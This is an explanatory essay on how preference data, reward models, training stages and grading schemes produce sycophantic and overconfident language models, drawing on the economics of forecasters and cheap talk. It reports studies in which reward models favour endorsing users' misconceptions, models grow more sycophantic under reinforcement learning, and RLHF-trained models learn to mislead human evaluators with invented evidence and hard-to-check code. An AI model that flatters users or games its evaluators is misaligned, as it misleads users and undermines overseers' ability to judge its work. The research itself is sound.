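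They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness votes in Anthropic's public dataset, which come from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split into named parts:

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The fitted number $\alpha_i$ shows how much the feature matters when the others are held fixed.

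The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the votes not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but even an effect that small can matter because strong optimization enlarges it.

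Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, compared an answer that convincingly endorsed it with an answer that corrected it. The reward model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

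The comparisons were demanding because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections also gave no details, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. Crowdworkers, who judged only the explained corrections and could not look anything up, mostly chose the truthful answer. They did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, which suggests they were missing errors as well as enjoying agreement.

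Optimizing answers against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on arguments the user liked or disliked. It was already sycophantic when this training began. The reward model also reduced sycophancy much less than it could have. When it was used to pick from 4,096 deliberately sycophantic attempts at the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

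A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid user claims from invalid ones. They used an AI grader to judge the user's claim in 41,783 exchanges from three datasets and to score how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

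| Type of exchange | Chatbot Arena: users of an open platform | HH-RLHF: crowdworkers acting as users | Community Alignment: annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
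| High stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Raters in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, favoured agreement, but much more strongly for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. In all three datasets, the two answers being compared most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally like flattery. They add that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to score agreement itself highly, even when the user is wrong.

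The same study found that a model can become sycophantic without training on human votes. The researchers trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions suppressed those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, so the 3-point difference isn't typical of AI judges in general.

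### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply when a model starts to learn from them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. It used SycEval for disputed facts, ELEPHANT for personal advice, and an opinion test that counts how often a model sides with a view the user stated. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

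| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
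| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest rise after fine-tuning was 11.7 points on the opinion test, during OLMo 3's last stage. That stage rewards answers a program can check, so it didn't directly involve anyone's approval.

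The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the later stages. On the opinion test, a model with no leaning would score 50%, so only the part above 50 reflects sycophancy. By that measure, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later sycophancy after fine-tuning. SmolLM3 already sided with users 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts small changes when a model already behaves one way nearly all the time.

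Yang and colleagues also recorded how each model's internal activity differed between agreeing and disagreeing with a user, then measured how strongly its training examples produced the same pattern. Examples from fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from fine-tuning.

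Those counts don't show which stage had more influence, because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate an entire answer, whereas preference training acts on the difference between the chosen and the rejected one. In all three models' data, the chosen answers scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on average, which fits what Sharma and colleagues found. The measure is also imperfect, since adding the pattern to a model's internal activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but barely affected OLMo 3 at the layer the researchers selected.

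The study shows that a model can become sycophantic even when its own preference training contributes little. It can't show the effect of training on live user approval, because none of these models learned from thumbs or hearts collected in a chatbot. One of SmolLM3's preference datasets appears, from its name, to pair answers from a large and a small version of the model Qwen3. If so, users had no part in those comparisons. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

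Earlier raters may have influenced the fine-tuning data indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of it was written by commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. A small model that imitates ChatGPT's answers could pick up whatever ChatGPT learned from its raters. A developer can also choose the answers that raters liked best as fine-tuning examples, so it is hard to tell whose approval shaped the data just from the stage in which it was used. In a preliminary check, the researchers found less of the sycophantic pattern in a Stanford collection of human preferences than in the data from either stage.

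Yang and colleagues think their results shift responsibility from users' tastes to developers' choices of data. The GPT-4o episode also supports that conclusion, because users didn't choose to have their clicks used as a reward.

Researchers have argued about the role of RLHF in sycophancy since the first measurements. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with a stated opinion, then asked the models which side of the issue they took. Larger models agreed with the user much more often than smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and even large models trained without RLHF were sycophantic.

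*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports an attempt to repeat one of these tests on OpenAI's models. The pre-trained models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user about 54% of the time, close to an even split. A commenter with access to pre-trained GPT-4 got 56.7%. Some versions with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic. Only text-davinci-003 had been trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning didn't explain why some models were sycophantic and others weren't.

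A researcher on the 2022 paper asked whether the two analyses had used different statistics. Repeating the new analysis with the paper's statistic gave very similar results, and so did matching the original prompt wording more closely. The most likely remaining explanation is that the companies trained their models on different text.

Pre-training text may matter more now. The three pre-trained models in Yang and colleagues' study sided with users 71% to 72% of the time, although on a wider set of topics. Text collected since ChatGPT appeared includes many conversations with chatbots, and a model trained on them may imitate an agreeable assistant before anyone trains it to be one. This can't explain the 2022 results, because those models predated ChatGPT, but it makes it harder to find a recent model that raters' preferences haven't influenced.

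### When the person who asked also rates

Users talking to the chatbot gave every thumbs-up in OpenAI's new signal and every heart in Meta's, whereas expert raters nearly always judge answers to someone else's question. This suggests the conjecture that sycophancy is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, whatever their expertise.

There are two reasons to expect this. The user is more likely than an outsider to hold the mistaken belief, having stated it, and so may trust an answer that fits it. The user also has more to lose from a correction, particularly if it concerns their own work or conduct. An outsider has no such stake, but may share the mistaken belief. Many people believe that green mucus needs antibiotics, so having another layperson rate the answer instead of the user might not help much there. It should help more in a quarrel between friends, where an outsider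 has no side to defend.

Sharma and colleagues noted that their crowdworkers were not the users who believed the misconceptions, and expected this to make the ratings more reliable. They didn't collect ratings from people who held those beliefs, so they couldn't compare the two groups. No published study appears to have had both askers and outsiders rate the same answers, so the evidence for the conjecture is indirect.

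The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared come closest to a test. Chatbot Arena users, who typically vote on answers to their own prompts, leaned towards agreement on invalid moral claims by 23.4 points. The lean was 3.4 points among the crowdworkers acting as users and slightly negative among the Community Alignment annotators. As the stakes rose, the Arena users' preference for agreement roughly doubled, while the crowdworkers' mostly disappeared. This pattern would be consistent with people protecting themselves more when more is at stake.

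Other differences between the datasets could also produce the gap. The raters saw different questions and followed different instructions, and the two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models. Some of the gap may also be chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 cases, and if the Arena and crowdworker categories were both close to that minimum, a difference of 20 points would roughly equal the margin of error.

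Studies such as Naveed and Fain's show that people rating their own conversations mark a chatbot down for opposing them, but those studies had no outside raters for comparison. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues offers weak evidence that a real personal stake adds little to this bias. People rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher both when they imagined themselves in a stranger's dispute and when they discussed a conflict of their own. The two experiments used different formats, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, asking outside raters to put themselves in the user's place may reproduce much of the bias they could otherwise avoid.

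*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that seven models were more sycophantic towards a belief when the user stated it in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else, by 13.6% on average. Models could learn this from training on askers' ratings, but they could also learn it from ordinary text, in which people are often more polite about the views of the person they are talking to.

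A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit people who hold a mistaken belief or are in a real dispute, let them ask a chatbot about it, and have them choose between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them. A layperson who shares the belief, a layperson who doesn't, and a specialist would then judge the same two answers. Any difference between the choices of the asker and the layperson who shares the belief would measure the effect of personal involvement. Any difference between the two laypeople would measure the effect of the belief, and the specialist's choice would show what knowledge adds. Some askers should also be specialists, because a programmer whose own code is under review may like agreement as much as anyone.

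The answer would affect how many experts a developer needs. In the earlier example, casual raters chose the agreeing answer 65% of the time, and experts had to supply more than 27% of the votes to outweigh them. If uninvolved laypeople chose it only 45% of the time, the correction would get most of the votes even without experts. Developers would still need ratings from the users who asked the questions for some purposes because, as OpenAI observes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

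## When do the ratings reward bold claims?

A user with no opinion on a question gives a model nothing to agree with, but may still prefer an answer that sounds confident. Professional forecasters are similarly tempted to make bolder claims than they believe. When everyone else predicts 2% growth, a forecaster who also expects 2% may publish a forecast of 3% to stand out. Whether this helps the forecaster depends on how the audience decides whom to trust.

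### Forecasters with two kinds of customer

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) describes forecasters who serve two kinds of customer. Intensive users follow each forecaster's performance closely, much as expert raters check answers. Occasional users go to whoever did best in the previous period. All the forecasters have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is.

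In an earlier version, a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Laster and colleagues express the trade-off as a wage. Employers deduct pay for inaccuracy, and forecasters who get the outcome exactly right split a publicity prize. The expected wage from forecasting $x$ is

$$w - s(\mu - x)^2 + bP\,\frac{f(x)}{n(x)}$$

Here $w$ is base pay, $\mu$ is the average expected outcome and $P$ is the prize. $f(x)$ is the probability that $x$ happens, and $n(x)$ is the number of people forecasting it. The weights $s$ and $b$ set how much accuracy and publicity count.

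Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. They care only about publicity, and those who turn out to be right share a publicity prize worth 100 equally. If everyone forecasts 2%, each has a 60% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize, and so expects to earn 0.6. Someone who switches to 3% has only a 20% chance of being right but would keep the whole prize, and so expects to earn 20. Others follow until 20 people forecast 1%, 60 forecast 2% and 20 forecast 3%. Each then expects to earn 1, and nobody gains by moving. The forecasters appear to disagree, although they all hold the same view of growth.

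Rewarding accuracy brings the forecasts closer together again. With a penalty of 1 for each squared percentage point of error, about 77 of the 100 people forecast 2%, and about 11 choose each of the other two forecasts. If only accuracy counted, all 100 would forecast 2%.

Suppose that 50 of the forecasters face this penalty and the other 50 don't. Moving from 2% to 3% offers both groups the same chance of publicity but penalizes only the first group. All 50 forecasters in the first group therefore stay at 2%, along with 10 from the second, and the remaining 40 split evenly between 1% and 3%. Laster and colleagues prove more generally that forecasters whose pay depends more on publicity never end up closer to the expected outcome than those whose pay depends more on accuracy.

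The average of all the forecasts is still accurate in this example because the high and low ones cancel out. But that is little help to a customer who follows only one forecaster, or to a chatbot user who reads only one answer.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on twenty years of December forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects predictions of US growth for the following year. The 1,197 forecasts came from 129 firms. The researchers expected independent forecasters, who benefit most from being noticed, to stray furthest from the consensus. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, to stay closest. On average, independents were 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus, securities firms about 0.52, banks about 0.41, and corporations 0.37.

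The type of firm explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% when forecasts above and below the consensus could cancel out. So the independents were not just habitual optimists or pessimists. But nobody measured how employers paid their forecasters, and the independents may have had poorer information or trusted their own methods too much. They also made the largest errors, which fits any of these explanations.

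The same data suggest that winning in one year was weak evidence of skill. Of 38 firms with long records, four beat the consensus in the first half of the period and ten in the second half, but none beat it in both.

### Caution from reputation, exaggeration from contests

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two ways of judging forecasters who each have some private evidence. If everyone expects growth of 2%, one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, that forecaster's honest forecast is 3%.

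In the first theory, the audience sees the outcome and uses it to judge how good the forecaster's evidence was. An audience that takes forecasts at face value will infer from a forecast of 3% growth that the evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth to be 3%, so evidence of 4% will probably look wrong by a percentage point. The forecaster would look better informed by forecasting 2.5%, which would suggest that the evidence pointed to 3%. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed therefore moves the forecast towards what everyone already believes.

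A sophisticated audience will recognize this, but Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that even then, no equilibrium reveals all of the forecaster's evidence. In one stable equilibrium, forecasters say only whether their evidence points above or below the common expectation. If growth and the error in the evidence both have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the audience takes "above" to mean about 2.6% and "below" to mean about 1.4%. These forecasts are unbiased but imprecise.

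The second theory is a contest with a very large number of entrants, in which whoever comes closest to the outcome takes the prize. Rivals crowd around 2%, so a forecaster who moves away from it will share the prize with fewer people if the bet succeeds. An honest forecaster would give their own evidence a weight of $\tau/(\tau+\nu)$, where $\tau$ is the precision of that evidence and $\nu$ is the precision of the common expectation. In the contest the weight rises to

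$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\nu\tau} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

When the two are equally precise, the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.62, and the forecast from 3% to about 3.2%.

Checking the outcome therefore doesn't guarantee either caution or boldness. The cautious result also assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Those who know they have excellent evidence may make extreme forecasts to show it. If the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters by the size of their errors, forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimates.

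Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two motives in one model and found that forecasts are honest only when the motives exactly cancel. They fitted the model to 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004. The forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of about 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13, so the contest motive seemed to dominate, though overconfidence could produce the same pattern. Marinovic and colleagues also found an even wider spread of forecasts in an anonymous survey, where publicity should not matter, although forecasters may send the same numbers to the survey and the magazine.

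*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the reputational theory in a laboratory with 94 participants. A reporter saw the coloured shell of a ball and told an evaluator a colour. The evaluator then saw the ball's hidden core and estimated the chance that the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched. In the other urn, the shell gave no clue to the core. The reporter earned more when the evaluator thought the informative urn more likely. Reporters who saw an orange shell could falsely say "blue", but not the reverse.

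In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80%. In the 80% rounds, a reporter who sees an orange shell should still put the chance of a blue core at 57%, and the theory predicts that they will always say "blue". In the 60% rounds that chance is only 33%, so honest reporting can be stable. Once participants had some practice, reporters chose to be honest 37% of the time in the 80% rounds and 49% of the time in the 60% rounds.

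The difference is in the predicted direction, but about half of the choices were dishonest even where honesty could have been stable. One reason is that the evaluators' actual behaviour made honesty barely more profitable than misreporting in the 60% rounds. In separate sessions, a program that trusted every report replaced the evaluators. Honesty then rose by about 17 percentage points in the 60% rounds and hardly changed in the 80% rounds.

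The human evaluators also erred, giving more credit for accurate "blue" reports, and less for inaccurate ones, in the 80% rounds than in other rounds. Reporters lied more often in those rounds, so a "blue" report was less informative. Like the receivers in Thaler's study, the evaluators had trouble accounting for the other side's incentives.

### When the rater doesn't see the outcome

Best-of-N selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring of several answers, is rather like a forecasting contest, and so is a rater's choice between two answers. This comparison is an interpretation, since the forecasting models were not about language models, but in all three, picking winners rewards variation because failures carry no penalty. Suppose cautious answers always score 0, while bold ones score +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both kinds average 0, but the best of eight bold answers will score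 +1 more than 99% of the time.

The resemblance is only partial, because Laster's forecasters spread out to avoid splitting the prize with other winners, and a language model's answers have no prize to split. More importantly, forecasters are judged against the actual growth figure, so a bold forecast wins only if it comes true, whereas a reward model scores answers by predicted approval, so a bold answer can win just by being convincing.

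Casual raters are in a similar position, because they rarely know the outcome when they rate an answer. Theory gives no single prediction for this case. Marinovic and colleagues note that a forecaster who cared only about reputation, and whose audience never saw the outcome, would always repeat the common expectation. This resembles the pandering in the reputation model of newspapers. But a source that knows its evidence is unusually good could instead exaggerate to show that it is.

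In the best-known experiment on unchecked approval, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models and asked people to judge their answers before and after the training. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to test each one.

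After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the models were barely more often correct. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions a model got wrong both before and after training. On the passages, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before training and 65% to 70% afterwards. For programs, the rate rose by about 18 points. Evaluators were often confident in these mistaken approvals.

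The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. These arguments are bold in the sense that they claim more than the evidence warrants, even where the wording is calm. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. The reward for a program depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose to imitate how the students checked code.

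Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts. The other learned from people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points in both cases. Giving raters unlimited time therefore did not prevent the problem, although it doesn't make them experts.

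The models date from 2023 and had only about 7 billion parameters, so the effect may not be the same size in 2026 systems. The training also changed the content and style of the answers together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from confident wording.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of wording. It gave five reward models pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Some answers began "The answer is", and others began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a confident correct answer first, then a hesitant correct one, then a hesitant wrong one, and a confident wrong one last.

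All five reward models gave significantly higher scores to plain wrong answers than to hesitant ones. When the correct answer was the hesitant one, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on these scores could raise its reward by no longer expressing doubt, without getting any more questions right.

Fein and colleagues were able to reduce this bias without retraining. They measured how each reward model's internal activity differed between hesitant and plain answers, and subtracted that difference. The corrected reward models tended to score plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hesitant answers higher where they couldn't. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently contained useful information about their own uncertainty, which a general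 bias toward plain answers had masked.

A related correction was less reliable. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model could pick the right answer. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

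These tests measured reward models, not people. Fein and colleagues used a single stock phrase on questions with known answers and did not trace the bias to any group of raters. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which human evaluators approved assertive but flawed answers. Neither study compares how strongly experts and casual raters respond to confident wording.

### How careful grading can reward guessing

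Raters who check every answer can still encourage bold claims if they give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors begin in pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. They argue that it often doesn't, because most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

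If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess on this exam earns an average of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

A blank earns 0, so guessing pays whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday. If an error costs $c$ points, the guess earns $p - c(1-p)$, and it beats a blank only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One leaves the other 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right. The guesser gets 70 answers right and 30 wrong.

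| Points lost for an error | Confidence at which guessing breaks even | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that leaves blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

Even with an error-free answer key, the scoring in the first row favors the model that makes 30 errors over the one that makes none. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for made-up answers would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. Their argument shows that the scoring encourages guessing, but not how much guessing it causes. A benchmark can also influence models that aren't trained directly on it, because developers can use its scores to choose between versions of a model.

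Expert raters who compare pairs of answers would set a different threshold. Suppose they always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to an error. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then beats "I don't know" in a share $p$ of their comparisons, so a reward model that can't separate right guesses from wrong ones will score guessing higher only when $p$ is above 50%. The threshold is the same on an exam that deducts a full point for an error.

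Adding casual raters lowers that threshold. Suppose they can't tell whether a guess is right and choose it over "I don't know" 70% of the time, an invented figure. With an expert share of $w$, guessing wins most of the pooled votes when

$$p > 0.7 - \frac{0.2}{w}$$

At an expert share of 80%, the guess needs a 45% chance of being right to win, and at 50%, a 30% chance. Once experts supply less than about 29% of the votes, the guess wins no matter how unlikely it is to be right. In this example, expert votes discourage guessing, whereas an exam that gives blanks and errors the same score encourages it, even with perfect grading.

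Human feedback doesn't always make matters worse. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and similar methods reduced made-up answers, including common misconceptions.

Outsiders can't tell how much casual raters' approval and exam-style scoring each contribute to guessing in commercial models, because the companies don't disclose what share of their ratings comes from experts or how they score "I don't know" in training.

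## When does one answer for both groups turn out honest, and when vague?

A model usually answers a question in much the same way no matter who will rate the answer, so if experts and casual raters want different things, one answer has to serve both. Economists have studied this problem in human speakers, such as a politician whose speech reaches both liberals and conservatives. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when such a speaker will tell the truth. Cheap talk means statements that carry no penalty in themselves, bind no one and can't be checked by the listener at the time. They found that a second audience can make a dishonest speaker honest, but can also do the reverse.

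### One speaker and two listeners

Suppose the speaker knows whether the user's claim is right (state 1) or wrong (state 2), but the two listeners don't. One listener stands for the experts and the other for the casual raters. After hearing the speaker, each listener accepts or rejects the claim. Both listeners want to get it right, but the speaker may have other interests. The table shows what the speaker gains from each listener's choice.

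| Listener's choice | User is right (state 1) | User is wrong (state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts the claim | $v_1$ | 0 |
| Expert rejects the claim | 0 | $v_2$ |
| Casual rater accepts the claim | $w_1$ | 0 |
| Casual rater rejects the claim | 0 | $w_2$ |

The speaker's payoff is set to zero when a listener is wrong, so a negative payoff when the listener is right means the speaker prefers the listener to be wrong. If $w_2$ is negative, for example, the speaker does better when casual raters keep believing a false claim.

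Suppose the speaker talks to the experts alone, and they believe what they hear. If the user is right, the truth earns the speaker $v_1$ and a lie earns 0. If the user is wrong, the truth earns $v_2$ and a lie again earns 0. Honesty in private therefore requires both gains to be positive, or at worst zero, which leaves the speaker indifferent. The same goes for $w_1$ and $w_2$ when the speaker talks to the casual raters alone. A speaker who addresses both groups at once adds up the gains, and honesty requires

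$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0$$

When these conditions fail, listeners who understand the speaker's incentives ignore the message, so no information gets through. Game theorists call this babbling. Honesty is possible when the conditions hold, but it isn't guaranteed. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that babbling can still happen, because a speaker whom nobody believes has no reason to say anything useful.

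A speaker who would be honest with each group in private will also be honest with both in public, because two positive gains add up to a positive one. The reverse isn't true, which leaves five cases:

- Full communication: the speaker can be honest with each group alone and with both together.
- One-sided discipline: the speaker can be honest with only one group in private, but that group's presence makes public honesty possible.
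- Subversion: the speaker can be honest with only one group in private, and the other group's presence ruins it.
- Mutual discipline: the speaker can't be honest with either group in private, but can be with both together.
- No communication: the speaker can't be honest in private or in public.

To apply this to raters, suppose the speaker gains 2 points whenever the experts reach the right conclusion, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ are (2, 2). With casual raters, the speaker gains 1 point when they correctly accept the user's claim but loses 1 when they correctly reject it, so the values are (1, −1). With only casual raters, the speaker would tell every user they were right. In public the gains add up to (3, 1), so the speaker does better by being honest in both states. This is one-sided discipline, and the casual raters get a truthful answer because the experts are listening too.

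If casual raters dislike corrections more strongly, with gains of (1, −3), the public total becomes (3, −1). The speaker now gains by endorsing the user's claim even when it is wrong, so neither group learns anything from the answer. This is subversion, because the experts would have received an honest answer in private.

Farrell and Gibbons give the two audiences' gains equal weight, but a pool of ratings may contain many more of one group than the other. If $k$ is the expert share, honesty about a user's mistake requires

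$$2k - 3(1-k) \ge 0$$

which holds once experts make up 60% of the pool. With the milder casual gains of (1, −1), a third is enough. These gains, like the earlier voting rates, are invented.

### Opposite biases can cancel out

Mutual discipline is the most surprising case. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. In private, it would always tell the rating agency that profits were good and the union that they were bad, so neither would believe it. In public, any false claim that helped it with one audience would hurt it with the other.

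Confidence could work the same way. Let state 1 now mean that the evidence is strong and state 2 that it is weak. The speaker can sound confident or cautious, and each listener then treats the question as settled or open. Suppose casual raters always reward confidence and experts always reward caution. With only one of these groups, the speaker would always use the tone that group rewards, so listeners could learn nothing from its tone about how strong the evidence is.

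Suppose the speaker's gains from honesty, under strong and weak evidence respectively, are (2, −1) with casual raters and (−1, 2) with experts. The total is (1, 1), so the speaker does best by sounding confident when the evidence is strong and cautious when it is weak. Honesty is best here because each group's preference is stronger when the evidence justifies it. If the gains were (2, −2) with casual raters and (−1, 1) with experts, the total would be (1, −1), and the speaker would always sound confident. Opposing biases that are equally strong in both states cancel only if they are exactly the same size.

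In this example, honesty is possible only when experts make up between a third and two-thirds of the pool, so adding experts doesn't always help. With 80% experts, a speaker who sounded confident about strong evidence would lose more with experts than they gained with casual raters, so they would hedge everything.

| Case with equal shares | Experts' gains | Casual raters' gains | Expert share at which honesty is possible |
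|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | Any |
| One-sided discipline | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 33% or more |
| Subversion | (2, 2) | (1, −3) | 60% or more |
| Mutual discipline | (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | 33% to 67% |
| No communication | (2, −1) | (1, −3) | None |

### When vagueness pays better than honesty

A speaker who could be honest may still prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee must decide now whether to stay or take another job. If the boss names the winner, the other employee leaves, but if the boss says nothing and both think they have a fair chance, both stay.

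Suppose keeping the future manager is worth 3 to the boss and keeping the other employee is worth 1. If the boss tells the truth, only the future manager stays, so the boss gets 3. Naming the wrong person gets the boss 1, and saying nothing gets 4, because both employees stay. The boss would therefore rather tell the truth than lie, but would rather say nothing than do either.

Silence works here because each employee, if told nothing, acts as though she will be promoted, and they can't both be right. Farrell and Gibbons call such a situation incoherent, although nobody in it is irrational. Each employee worries more about leaving a job where she would have been promoted than about staying in one where she won't be. When both listeners would act as if the same state were true, silence can't do better than honesty, because an honest speaker could always produce the same behaviour by choosing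 the message that matches that state.

Their Proposition 3 covers the incoherent case. Under mutual discipline, the speaker may prefer silence in both states. Under one-sided discipline, silence may be better on average but can't be better in both states. Under full communication, honesty is always better.

The example of confidence and caution can be incoherent too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the evidence is strong. Experts, who worry about false certainty, treat a question as settled only if that chance is above 75%. Casual raters, who want to move ahead, treat it as settled if the chance is above 25%. Without further information, the experts will treat the question as open and the casual raters will treat it as settled, which is what the speaker wants from each group. With the gains in the table and both groups weighted equally, the speaker gets 2 points for an answer that reveals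 nothing and 1 point for an honest answer, whether the evidence is strong or weak.

An answer of this kind about the cold might be "These infections usually clear up, although every case is different." A casual rater can take it as reassurance and an expert as suitable caution, but neither learns how strong the evidence is. Psychologists have a similar explanation for evasive talk. *EvasionBench* (2026), which tests whether software can spot executives dodging analysts' questions, cites a 1990 proposal by Bavelas and colleagues that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them.

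Vagueness of this kind can also last, because a speaker who already gets what they want from both listeners has no reason to clarify. Silence is less stable when both listeners would otherwise act alike. The silent speaker then often has a reason to speak up, and can truthfully add that they would have no reason to make the claim if it were false. That argument should persuade a rational listener, so the silence tends to break down.

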